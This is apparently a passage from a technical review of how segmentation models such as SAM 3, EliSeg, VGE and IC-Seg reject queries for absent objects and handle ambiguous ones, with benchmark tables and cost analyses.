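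Liang and colleagues credit the presence head with SAM 3's robustness to changed surfaces and contexts, but the surface results don't support this. OWLv2 combined with the first SAM accepts fewer of the misleading phrases (7.0%) and has a higher IL_MCC (0.85 against 0.78) without a presence head. SAM 3 is clearly ahead on context edits (0.86 against 0.70), but the two systems also differ in their encoders and the amount and kind of training data, and nobody ran SAM 3 on CAFE without the presence head.

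The presence head can't prevent a hallucinated mask when its own score is wrong. SAM 3 keeps a mask only if the product of its presence and match scores is above 0.5, so the presence score was above 0.5 for every hallucinated mask. The head was trained on the same image-phrase pairs as the rest of the model, and if those pairs seldom contrasted living doves with crystal ones, scoring presence separately would not teach the model to tell them apart.

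### An agent that checks the masks

Liang and colleagues also built an agent in which GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, uses SAM 3 as a tool. The agent works much like the one in *SAM 3*. It has ten turns for each query and must zoom in on a mask at least once before accepting any.

In one successful case, the query was "ECG Monitor" and the picture showed a desktop computer in a room edited to look medical. SAM 3 marked the computer. The agent noted that the screen had no waveforms or leads, tried "patient monitor", got no masks and reported that the object was absent.

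The agent's results, again with the acceptance of correct phrases calculated from IL_MCC, are:

| Edit | Misleading accepted, SAM 3 | Misleading accepted, agent | Correct accepted, SAM 3 | Correct accepted, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 10.3% | 8.1% | 88% | 99% |
| Context | 7.9% | 12.0% | 94% | 99% |
| Material | 66.3% | 29.2% | 42% | 91% |
| All | 21.2% | 13.5% | 80% | 97% |

The agent more than halves the errors for changed materials. For changed contexts, it accepts about 24 more misleading phrases in 593 images, but it also accepts more correct ones, and IL_MCC rises slightly, from 0.86 to 0.88. The main difference for changed contexts is that the agent draws masks more often, so a robot builder worried about hallucinated masks might prefer SAM 3 alone.

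The agent helps more by reducing false rejections than by rejecting misleading phrases. Over the whole benchmark, it raises the acceptance of correct phrases by 17 points and lowers the acceptance of misleading ones by 8, although Liang and colleagues conclude that it mainly improves the rejection of misleading phrases. The larger gain on correct phrases makes sense because an agent that gets no mask for "amethyst crystal" can try "statue" or "bird" and then judge whether the resulting mask fits the original request.

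The agent's instructions probably explain some of its readiness to accept queries. The instructions are to mark a related object if the query is slightly inaccurate, and to report an absence only when the query clearly contradicts the image. If the agent runs out of turns, the system returns SAM 3's latest masks by default.

The instructions also warn the agent that an object's surface, context or material may have been altered, which are the three kinds of edit in the benchmark. An ordinary user's agent wouldn't have this help. Even with the warning, the agent can be fooled by these edits. Asked for a "toy tiger" in a picture of toy animals, it zoomed in on a toy bird painted with stripes, confirmed the stripes and accepted the mask.

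### Does a crystal dove test perception or word meaning?

Most people would call a crystal dove a dove. Older datasets allow for this. In LVIS, a large collection of labelled objects, a toy deer can count as a toy, a deer and a toy deer. If CAFE had used "dove" as its misleading phrase, SAM 3's answer would have been reasonable.

Liang and colleagues anticipated the problem and added restrictive words, so the phrases are "living dove", "real airplane" (for a cloud in the shape of one) and "functional blender" (for one made of wax). Those words make the masks wrong by any ordinary reading. It remains unclear why SAM 3 draws them. It may not detect that the bird is made of crystal, or it may detect the crystal but the word "living" may not affect its output.

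SAM 3 accepted correct phrases such as "amethyst crystal" only 42% of the time. This seems to favour a failure of perception, since a model that recognized the material should have accepted them more often. But SAM 3 was trained to find objects by the names people use for them, and it might have rejected "amethyst crystal" because that is an odd name for a sculpture of a bird. The benchmark's rules exclude an edit if people would still naturally name the result by its material and its old category, as with a marble toilet. "Crystal dove" is such a name, so this example arguably should have been excluded.

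There is better reason to suspect the word "living". SAM 3's phrases come largely from image captions and a catalogue of concepts. People rarely caption a photograph "a living dove", because a photographed dove is normally alive, so the model has had few chances to learn that the word can exclude an object. Meta's researchers did train it to reject some phrases with adjectives that don't describe anything visible, such as "a smart person", but they did this to stop it from judging people. The model may in effect treat a phrase like "living dove" as "dove".

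Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing SAM 3 on the original and edited photographs with the prompts "crystal dove" and "living dove". If the model ignores the first word, it would mark the bird in all four cases. If it distinguishes the two prompts but can't detect the material, it would accept "living dove" and reject "crystal dove" for both pictures. If it detects the crystal but doesn't treat "living" as ruling it out, it would accept "crystal dove" only for the sculpture and "living dove" for both.

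The agent had help with both perception and meaning, so its lower error rate doesn't show which kind of help reduced the errors. It could zoom in on the object, and its instructions classify a marble statue of a person as a sculpture, not a person, which is the same convention CAFE uses to score answers. Removing that instruction but keeping the zoom tool would show how much of the fall in error rate from 66.3% to 29.2% comes from a closer look.

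## Separate checks that the object exists

SAM 3's presence score comes from the same network that draws the masks, trained on the same image-phrase pairs. Developers can instead use a separate component to check whether the object is present, and draw a mask only if it finds the object. SESAME's cascade, in which LLaVA checked for the object before LISA segmented it, was an early example. This approach doesn't require retraining the segmenter, so it works even with one that wasn't trained to reject queries.

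The check usually takes one of three forms. A system can abstain when an object detector gives no region a high enough score, ask a vision-language model whether the object is in the picture, or use a small trained verifier to check whether a proposed region fits the query. To reject a query for a banana in a picture of apples, the detector has to give every apple a low score, the vision-language model has to answer "no", or the verifier has to reject each proposed apple as a match for "banana".

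Ma and colleagues compared all three, using two models whose weights they left unchanged. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, proposes 300 boxes for each picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes the picture and the query and outputs the coordinates of a box, and the system picks the proposal that overlaps this box most. Like a segmentation model, the system must decide whether to abstain, though it outputs a box instead of a mask.

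They made no-target queries by pairing descriptions with the wrong pictures, so that 30% of the queries had no target. They chose every threshold on RefCOCOg's validation set and kept it for all other tests. On RefCOCOg's test set, the results were:

| Check | Correct box when present | Rejected when absent | All queries handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0% | 60.6% |
| Detector threshold | 73.4% | 44.6% | 64.8% |
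| Yes/no answer | 78.2% | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Yes/no answer, tuned threshold | 85.4% | 92.9% | 87.7% |
| Trained verifier | 85.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |

In the detector row, Grounding DINO also chooses the box, which it gets right 78.1% of the time without a threshold.

### Why detector scores are a weak test

The detector threshold rejects fewer than half of the queries for absent objects, although most of them should be easy to reject. One likely reason is that Grounding DINO scores each candidate by its best match to any single word in the query. For "the blue apple", a red apple can score highly on "apple" alone. In the validation set, the threshold accepted 81% of no-target queries when the picture contained something of the right category, and 44% when it didn't.

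A threshold works better when the scores take the whole query into account. In *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), the Spirit AI Agent Team trained Grounding DINO alongside a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B. The detector's candidates use the vision-language model's internal vectors at six layers, and a last step corrects each candidate's score using that model's representation of the query. The system, called VGE, keeps the boxes that score above a threshold and removes duplicates, or returns an empty list if no box passes.

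Unlike SAM 3, VGE has no presence score, so it trains every candidate towards a low score when the query has no target.

The team tested VGE on gRefCOCO with the original queries, paraphrases and versions with extra context. These scores are averages over the three. The score is N-acc for queries with no target and F1 for the others. F1 penalizes both missed objects and extra boxes.

| System | No target, testA | One, testA | Several, testA | No target, testB | One, testB | Several, testB |
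|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, trained | 62.7 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 27.2 | 90.4 | 69.7 | 14.8 | 83.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 89.4 | 73.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 75.1 | 69.6 |
| VGE | 86.0 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 71.0 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B more than triples its rejections on testA but lowers its score on single-target queries by 16.5 points. VGE rejects almost as many queries, and its single-target score drops much less. On testB, however, the fine-tuned model has a rejection rate eight points higher than VGE's and is slightly better on single-target queries, so VGE's advantage depends on the images.

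VGE does best on RoboRefIt, a dataset of robot scenes. On the testA split, it scores 97.5 with no target, 94.5 with one and 96.0 with several, ahead of every other system tested. It also handles requests with extra context, such as "The red cups can wait; find the blue bowl." Such context lowered the trained Grounding DINO's overall score on testA from 94.4 to 62.6, while VGE's stayed at 95.2. VGE's threshold was chosen separately for each dataset, so a robot in a new setting might need its own.

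### Asking whether the object is there

For the yes/no check, Ma and colleagues put the query into the question "Is there … in the image?" and asked for a one-word answer. They also computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The plain check accepts the query when the score is above 0, meaning that "yes" is more likely than "no". The best threshold on the validation set was −3.58, which lets the system draw a box as long as "yes" has at least a 2.7% chance against "no". If the probabilities were well calibrated, the best threshold would have been near 50%, so Qwen2.5-VL answers "no" to detailed descriptions much too often.

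The tuned threshold works well on RefCOCOg but transfers poorly to gRefCOCO's harder no-target queries. Ma and colleagues used only the two test splits because the released validation file is incomplete.

| Check | N-acc, testA | Correct box for one target, testA | N-acc, testB | T-acc, testB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 90.7% | 7.1% | 98.8% |
| Yes/no answer | 87.5% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
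| Yes/no answer, tuned threshold | 66.5% | 89.3% | 62.2% | 92.9% |
| Trained verifier | 74.4% | 86.0% | 64.1% | 89.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's plain yes/no answer rejects about 88% of no-target queries on testA, although the model was not trained for this task. *AnchorSeg*, which was trained on gRefCOCO, rejects 72%. But on testB the yes/no answer also rejects 21% of queries that have a target, while early gRefCOCO models rejected about 4% of such queries on the validation set.

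Ma and colleagues rank the plain answer first because it gets exactly the right boxes for the most queries, 51.9% on testB against 47.7% for the tuned threshold. That measure misses much of the harm from false rejections because the system returns only one box. It already fails about nine in ten multi-target queries, so rejecting them barely lowers its score. The tuned threshold is right most often about whether a target is present (84%), followed by the verifier (82%) and the plain answer (80%). The plain answer's false rejections would lower the score more for a segmenter that handled several targets well.

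The plain yes/no answer does better when a query has one wrong detail. On 729 RefCOCOg descriptions with an edited attribute, it rejected 87%, compared with 57% for the tuned threshold and 38% for the verifier. On GroundingME, a set of difficult requests about high-resolution pictures, the yes/no answer rejected only 22% of the no-target requests and cut the share of present objects with a correct box from 24% to 11%.

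### What the verifier looks at

The verifier in this comparison is a tiny network that trains in about a minute. It takes a vector that Qwen2.5-VL computes from the query and the image, a vector for the proposed region, and the two vectors' similarity score. It outputs the probability that the object is present.

The existence check is meant to inspect a region, but it makes little use of it. Ma and colleagues retrained the check with one input at a time and measured how often it ranked a random query for a present object above a random query for an absent one. It succeeded 93.1% of the time with the region alone and 99.5% with the query vector alone, which matched its performance with all three inputs. A simple linear classifier on Qwen2.5-VL's internal vector did equally well.

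So Qwen2.5-VL already represents whether the object is present, at least for these mostly easy negatives. Yet when asked for a box, it returns none for only 17% of them. This supports the idea that models can still detect that an object is missing even when their usual answer format keeps that information out of their output.

The verifier probably struggles with edited attributes because its training negatives were descriptions of other pictures, which it could usually reject without checking a colour. Adding gRefCOCO's no-target queries to the training data raised its N-acc on testB from 65% to 82%, but lowered its T-acc from 89% to 73%. The plain yes/no question scores higher on both without any training.

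Ma and colleagues also tested a check that does depend on the region. They drew a red box around each of the five best candidates and asked Qwen2.5-VL whether the box matched the description. If it rejected all five, the system abstained. On RefCOCOg's validation set, the system abstained on 95% of queries for absent objects, but it returned a correct box for only 69% of queries for present objects, compared with 87% without the check. The check also requires a separate question for each candidate.

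### Replacing SAM 3's presence score

Verifiers that check masks have given better results. Meta's researchers built two to check the training data for *SAM 3*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a multimodal language model, on people's decisions to accept or reject masks. Both verifiers take the picture, the phrase and the proposed masks as input. The exhaustivity verifier checks whether the masks cover every object that matches the phrase, and the mask verifier checks whether each mask is accurate and fits the phrase.

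In one experiment, the exhaustivity verifier's score replaced SAM 3's presence score. The researchers then used the mask verifier to remove bad masks as well:

| System | IL_MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| With exhaustivity verifier | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| With both verifiers | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Human annotators | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

The exhaustivity verifier raises cgF1, which combines presence decisions with mask quality, by 7.2 points. Better presence decisions would directly explain less than half of that gain, since an IL_MCC of 0.86 with the old pmF1 gives a cgF1 of only 56.7. The rest comes from a higher pmF1, which is measured only on pictures that contain the object. The new score can't improve a mask's outline, but it can change which masks pass the 0.5 threshold. SAM 3's own score was therefore probably suppressing many correct masks,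 as one might expect when most phrases in the training data had no target.

Together, the verifiers close 44% of the gap to human annotators. The test suits them because they were trained on the same kind of human judgements that it uses as correct answers. In new subject areas, the mask verifier worked well without further training, but the exhaustivity verifier needed some new human labels. A developer who wants to replace the presence score on medical scans, for example, would probably have to collect such labels too. SAM 3 alone takes 30 milliseconds per picture on a fast graphics card. A language model would add to that time, but *SAM 3* gives no timing for the combination.

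### EliSeg and findings that a report only mentions

A radiology report often names abnormalities that the X-ray doesn't show. It may rule one out ("no effusion"), describe one that has since cleared up, or mention one that the radiologist can't exclude. A segmenter that treats every medical term as a request will draw masks for all of them. Comparisons between two scans make it harder to tell which findings need masks, because an enlarged heart that is "unchanged" is still enlarged and should get one.

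*EliSeg* (August 2026) goes through a chest X-ray report sentence by sentence and segments seven kinds of finding, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia. A mention is eligible for a mask only if the sentence states that the finding is present now. The system works in four steps:

1. A segmenter reads the X-ray, the sentence and the sentences before it in the same section of the report. It outputs up to three [SEG] tokens, a [REJ] token or nothing, and draws a mask for each [SEG].
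2. A frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B, acting as the verifier, reads only the text. It labels each of the seven findings as positive, negated, prior, uncertain or not mentioned.
3. A program compares the two results. They agree if both call for the same action and the same number of masks.
4. If they disagree, the verifier's result wins. If it found no eligible finding, the system draws nothing. Otherwise, the segmenter runs again with the verifier's number of [SEG] tokens.

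Suppose the sentence is "The effusion has resolved" and the segmenter proposes one mask. The verifier labels the effusion "prior" and counts no eligible findings, so the system discards the mask.

Unlike the other checks, this verifier doesn't use the image. It checks whether the radiologist reported the finding, not whether the X-ray shows it. If the report is wrong, the verifier can't detect the error and may even override a segmenter that correctly produced no mask. It also compares only the number of masks, so it misses errors that swap one finding for another.

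The false segmentation rate (FSR) measures how often ineligible mentions lead to masks:

FSR = (ineligible mentions that get a mask) / (all ineligible mentions)

FSR is therefore 100% minus N-acc. The test has 600 ineligible mentions, 200 each of negated, prior and uncertain ones. EliSeg drew masks for 85 of them, an FSR of 14.2%. The table also gives the IoU on 1,008 real findings, pooled as in cIoU, both when the system receives the list of eligible findings and when it has to work from the report. ROSALIA is the chest X-ray segmenter that EliSeg's own segmenter started from, and CheXbert extracts findings from reports.

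| System | FSR | IoU, findings given | IoU, from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVA | 3.5% | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| CheXbert, then GSVA | 1.0% | 1.4 | not reported |
| ROSALIA | 58.0% | 56.3 | 40.8 |
| CheXbert, then ROSALIA | 24.7% | 56.3 | 53.9 |
| *EliSeg* | 14.2% | 60.8 | 59.4 |

GSVA has the lowest FSR of any segmenter without a separate check, but its IoU of 1.4 shows that it segments almost nothing. When given the name of each real finding, it had an average boundary error of 1,422 pixels, where a missing mask counts as 1,448. Its low FSR therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish a current finding from a resolved one.

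*EliSeg* reports an FSR of 14.2% alongside an IoU of 60.8, which was measured with the list supplied. The IoU without the list, 59.4, is the better figure for ordinary use, where nobody supplies it. This difference in setup matters more for CheXbert with ROSALIA. When the findings are given, CheXbert can't wrongly drop any, so the IoU doesn't reflect its false rejections. When it works from the report instead, the IoU is 53.9.

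Most of EliSeg's remaining errors involve past findings. It drew masks for 2% of negated mentions, 11.5% of uncertain ones and 29% of mentions of past findings. Mentions of past findings make up a third of the test but only about 2% of the sentences of these three kinds in the training reports. If the test had the same mix as the training reports, the FSR would be about 6%.

### What a separate check costs

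In Ma and colleagues' system, writing a box takes 588 milliseconds. The yes/no question adds 99 milliseconds. The verifier adds 239, mostly because it needs the detector's proposals, though queries about the same image can share those. EliSeg's verifier is much slower, taking 2.9 seconds per sentence, about two thirds of the total, because each call includes long instructions and 17 examples. Processing eight sentences together roughly halves that time.

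VGE avoids a second call by using the vision-language model's internal vectors directly, and takes 140 milliseconds per query on gRefCOCO. The Spirit AI team calls this 13 times faster than the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, but a few very slow answers inflate Qwen's average time. By the median, VGE is about five times faster.

A check can also do more harm than good when most objects are present. On RefCOCOg's test set, the plain yes/no answer lowers accuracy by 8.4 points on present objects and raises it by 97.8 points on absent ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of queries have no target, and the share might be lower than that in a photo editor. The verifier and the tuned threshold still help when only 5% of queries have no target.

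Adding a second check may help less than expected. On the same test set, the yes/no answer wrongly accepted 2.2% of no-target queries and the verifier 3.7%. Of these no-target queries, 1.3% passed both checks, compared with the 0.08% expected if the errors were independent. Both checks rely on Qwen2.5-VL, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and some of the mismatched descriptions may be true of the new picture. A check based on a different model might add more.

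EliSeg's verifier can make the segmenter run again, so it can recover an object the segmenter missed, which a check that only filters can't do. In a sample of 270 sentences with real findings, the segmenter first drew no mask for 10% and too few masks for another 12%. The second run greatly improved the overlap in both groups. *EliSeg* doesn't report how much the verifier alone lowers the FSR.

If the segmenter can't refuse, every query that the check wrongly accepts produces a hallucinated mask. *EliSeg* tested three medical segmenters that drew a mask for all 600 ineligible mentions. When CheXbert screened the mentions first, each segmenter still drew masks for the 189 (31.5%) that CheXbert wrongly accepted. ROSALIA, which sometimes refuses, drew masks for about 148 with the same check. Its refusals stopped roughly 41 of CheXbert's errors, so the ability to refuse remains useful even with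 a separate check.

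## Queries that fit several objects or have several readings

A query can be unclear even when its target is plainly in the picture. Three kinds of ambiguity matter for segmentation:

- A singular description can fit several objects, as "the cup" does when three cups stand on a table.
- A word can have several meanings. On a desk with a pet cage beside the keyboard, "mouse" could mean the animal or the computer device.
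- The extent of an object can be vague. A mask for "mirror" might include the frame or only the glass.

The mouse and the mirror are examples from *SAM 3*. *Revisit to Segment* (2026), which studies queries that need reasoning, found that some of its model's apparent errors involved queries that didn't make clear how much of an object to segment. One query could mean a handrail or the whole railing, and another could mean a fan's control unit or just its knob. Each query had only one reference mask, so a reasonable answer could score badly.

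*Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined 265 ambiguous questions about images. Of these, 61.5% could refer to several objects of one category, and 31% to objects of different categories, usually because the question was as vague as "What is this?" Questions were rarely ambiguous because a word had two meanings or because it was unclear how much of the image they referred to. The mix depended heavily on who asked. Among the ambiguous questions that people with visual impairments asked about their own photographs, 89% were vague in this way.

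### Why a rejection token doesn't fit

If an image shows three cups and the query is "the cup", a [REJ] token would be wrong, because it marks the object as absent and the probability that a cup is present is close to 1. The uncertainty is about which cup the user means. If nothing favours one cup over the others, each has a one-third probability of being the intended one.

Absence and ambiguity also have different remedies. When a cup seems to be missing, a robot can look more closely or search another room. When there are three cups, looking more closely won't help, because only the user knows which one they meant. A control program that receives the same signal in both cases can't tell whether to search or ask the user.

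Using one signal for both absent and ambiguous objects would be enough to stop a robot from cutting the wrong thing, but it might well increase false rejections on clear queries too. A picture with three cups would be labelled the same way as a picture with none, so the model would learn that [REJ] can follow the name of a plainly visible object.

### Segment everything, guess, offer a choice or ask

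When a query fits several objects, a model can segment all of them. Ding and colleagues point out that the original definition of referring segmentation didn't limit the number of targets, and that later datasets introduced the rule of "one expression, one object". gRefCOCO removes this limit by including expressions with multiple targets. Segmenting everything suits a photo editor whose user wants to brighten all the cups, but not a robot told to bring "the cup". It also fails when a word has two meanings, such as "mouse", because masking both the animal and the device includes something the user didn't mean.

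Another option is to pick the likeliest reading. With three equally likely cups, that is wrong two times in three.

A model can also return several masks and let the user choose. The first SAM did this for mouse clicks, because a click on a bicycle's tyre might mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. A person can choose between two outlines at a glance, but a robot's program needs another way to choose.

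The last option is to ask. Let *H* be the harm from a wrong mask, *C* the cost of a question, and *p* the probability of the likeliest reading. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. If the answer always settles the matter, asking is better when

1 − *p* > *C*/*H*

In a photo editor, undoing a wrong mask may take no longer than answering a question, so *C*/*H* is about 1 and the model should never ask. For a robot holding a knife, *C*/*H* might be 0.05, so it should ask whenever the most likely reading has a probability below 95%.

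### How SAM 3 settles on one reading

SAM 3 returns every object that matches a phrase, so three cups are no problem for it. Conflicting readings are. Suppose half of the annotators took "mouse" to mean the animal and half the device. A candidate mask on the animal is then correct in half of the training examples and wrong in the other half. If the model gives it a score *s*, the average loss is

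−½ ln *s* − ½ ln(1 − *s*)

which is lowest at *s* = 0.5. The same holds for the device, so the model learns to give each reading about 50%. That is also SAM 3's cut-off for drawing a mask, so small differences decide whether the user gets both, one or neither. Meta's researchers found that a model trained this way tended to output several valid but conflicting readings, sometimes with overlapping masks.

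Their solution is an extra component called the ambiguity head, which works in three steps:

1. Two small networks, called experts, each score all the candidates.
2. During training, the loss of each expert is calculated against the annotation, and only the expert with the lower loss is updated.
3. A classifier learns to predict which expert will have the lower loss. In use, SAM 3 takes the scores of the expert that the classifier picks.

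Suppose one expert favors the animal. It has the lower loss whenever the annotator marked the animal, so those examples train it to favor the animal more, while examples with the device train the other expert. This keeps both experts from drifting back to 50%, as they would if every example updated both. Two experts worked best, and more than three were harder to train.

The ambiguity head reduced the number of overlapping objects in the output by 15%. To detect overlaps, the researchers divided the shared area by the area of the smaller mask. A 50-pixel knob inside a 1,000-pixel control unit scores 1 on this measure, although the two have an IoU of only 0.05. The 15% figure doesn't cover readings whose objects don't overlap, such as the animal and the device, or measure how often the classifier picks the reading the user intended.

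The head changes only the candidates' match scores, not the presence score, so SAM 3 treats absence and ambiguity separately. But it resolves the ambiguity without alerting the user. A developer could instead show both readings when the classifier scores them almost equally.

Users can correct SAM 3 by drawing boxes around objects it missed or wrongly included. In a simulation, three such boxes raised cgF1, the score that combines presence decisions with mask quality, by 21.6 points over text alone. Boxes help correct which objects are selected, but not how much of each object is masked. *SAM 3* describes the model's behaviour as undefined when a user types "fish" and then boxes only a tail, and recommends changing the text.

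### What best-of-three scoring forgives

Where a phrase in SA-Co/Gold has three annotations, only the one that best fits the model's output counts. Suppose two experts took "mouse" to mean the device and one took it to mean the animal. With perfect masks, the F1 scores would be:

| Output | Against "device" | Against "animal" | Best of three | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| device only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
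| animal only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Best-of-three scoring gives full marks to any reading that at least one expert chose, even if most users would mean something else. Returning both readings lowers the score by a third, although on average it agrees with the experts as well as the best guess does. A clarifying question would score zero because it includes no mask. This scoring is fair to a model that picks a defensible reading, but it gives developers no reason to build one that reports the ambiguity.

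Accepting a match with any expert's annotation can also leave errors about an object's presence unpenalized. The experts disagreed about whether "Jeep" applied to one vehicle, so a model would match at least one expert whether it produced a mask or abstained. A hard negative with a single annotation has only one accepted answer.

The human score depends heavily on which annotators are compared. On phrases with three annotations, people score a cgF1 of 76.2 when the comparison uses the two who agree best, but 55.5 when it uses a random pair. SAM 3's score isn't comparable with either figure because it covers a larger set of phrases. The test probably contains less ambiguity than ordinary use, because annotators could reject phrases that were too vague.

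### A segmenter that asks first

Most work on clarifying questions concerns boxes or text answers. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest system for masks, IC-Seg, which handles images and video. A Qwen3-VL model processes the picture and the query. If several objects fit, it generates a question about one feature, such as position or colour, with a limit of five questions. It then passes a box and a point to SAM 2, which draws the mask.

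IC-Seg is trained by reinforcement learning on 120 examples, with a larger model simulating a user who knows the intended target. Training rewards both an accurate location and questions that narrow the choice. With *N* equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits, and the reward for narrowing the choice is the share of this uncertainty that the dialogue removes. Going from six candidates to two removes (2.58 − 1)/2.58, or 61%. A further reward, equal to the share of questions that eliminated at least one candidate, discourages repetition.

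To test the system, Yang, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,500 ambiguous video queries, many of them made by stripping details from clear ones. Only one object counts as correct for each query. The score averages mask overlap and boundary accuracy, out of 100. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter version:

| Objects that fit | Queries | Qwen3-VL, no questions | IC-Seg | Questions asked |
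|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 35.7 | 63.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 to 5 | 600 | 24.6 | 54.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 or more | 500 | 17.3 | 40.3 | 3.0 |

SAM 3 scores 18.6 overall, partly, no doubt, because it is designed to mark every match.

Letting a model question the user isn't enough. With the same simulated user, the untrained Qwen3-VL scored only 30.4 overall, against 52.0 for IC-Seg, and in the published examples it simply guessed. Training with a reward for location alone raised the score to 46.4, but the model asked 3.8 questions per query and often repeated itself. The added rewards cut the number of questions to 2.5 per query. The simulation seems realistic enough, since on 150 of the queries IC-Seg scored 55.1 with five human users and 53.6 with the simulated one.

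Even so, IC-Seg generates more questions than necessary, averaging 1.8 when one good question can distinguish between two objects. Each query takes 2.2 seconds instead of 0.9, and a person would need more time to read and reply.

The test has no clear queries, so it can't measure how often IC-Seg asks needless questions about them. The rewards don't address this either. If only one object fits, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 1 = 0, so the share removed is undefined. If the model asks nothing, the share of useful questions is also undefined. IC-Seg does slightly better than its base model on ReasonSeg, whose queries are meant to have one answer, so the training hasn't damaged its segmentation. That result doesn't include a count of questions, however.

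The simulated user also always wants something that is in the video. If a real user wanted a blue cup and there were only red ones, asking "left, middle or right?" would not help. A complete system would need to check that the object is present before asking, with separate outputs for "not here" and "which one?"

### Missing some of the candidates

A model can ask a useful clarifying question only if it can identify the objects the request might mean. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) tests this ability with CandVG, a benchmark of 1,249 dialogues that begin with an ambiguous request, such as "Can you pass me the drink?" After each turn, the model has to draw a bounding box around every object that the request could still mean.

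On the 2,284 samples where several objects remain possible, the best model, GPT-5.6, has an F1 of 0.65, while human annotators agree at about 0.94. Most models miss candidates more often than they add wrong ones. Qwen3.5-27B is the most accurate model once the dialogue has singled out one object (82%), but its F1 is only 0.44 while several remain possible, because it narrows the candidates to too few too early. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B starts with more of the right candidates but doesn't drop them as the dialogue rules them out.

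Nearly all the models do better on gRefCOCO's multi-target expressions, whose wording usually indicates that several objects are wanted. Telling the larger Qwen models to list all plausible objects before eliminating any raised the share they found by about 9 percentage points. Smaller models didn't benefit consistently.

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), which also studied bounding boxes, found that models handle ambiguity in the language much better than ambiguity in the scene. Dialogue helped most when it made clear what a pronoun or an omitted word referred to.

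### The cost of needless questions

A model can learn to ask questions too often, just as LISA learned to draw masks too often. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) notes that every dialogue in InViG, a common training set for robots that locate objects, contains at least one question. A model trained on it therefore asks even when the request is clear.

CLUE adds a separate detector that decides when to ask for clarification. The detector uses the language model's attention map, which shows how strongly the request's words are linked to each part of the image. With two apples on the table, "the apple" produces two peaks, while "the red apple" produces one. A small network uses the map to classify the request as ambiguous or clear. On 200 requests about real photographs, half of them ambiguous, the detector caught 87% of the ambiguous ones. It also flagged 41% of the clear ones, calculated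 from its precision of 68%. A version in which the fine-tuned language model gave a yes-or-no answer did better, catching 88% of the ambiguous requests and flagging 23% of the clear ones.

*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with visual questions, which are answered in text. The researchers prompted three models to ask which object the user meant or to answer for each candidate, and reinforced the prompt by adding a fixed vector to the models' internal activations. The models then asked or gave multiple answers for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones. When the researchers first used a classifier to judge whether each question was ambiguous, and reversed the vector for clear ones, the rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%. The share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

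Half of the questions in that test were ambiguous, but ambiguity may be much rarer in practice. When Chen and colleagues labelled 4,440 questions from two existing datasets, only 165 (3.7%) were ambiguous. At that rate, a segmentation model with AmbiSteer's error rates would ask about 19 clarifying questions for every 100 queries, and fewer than 3 of them would be needed. If guesses on ambiguous queries were wrong two times in three, those 19 questions would prevent about 1.8 wrong masks. Asking would then be worthwhile only if a wrong mask did more than ten times as much harm as a clarifying question, which is plausible for the robot with a knife but not for the photo editor.
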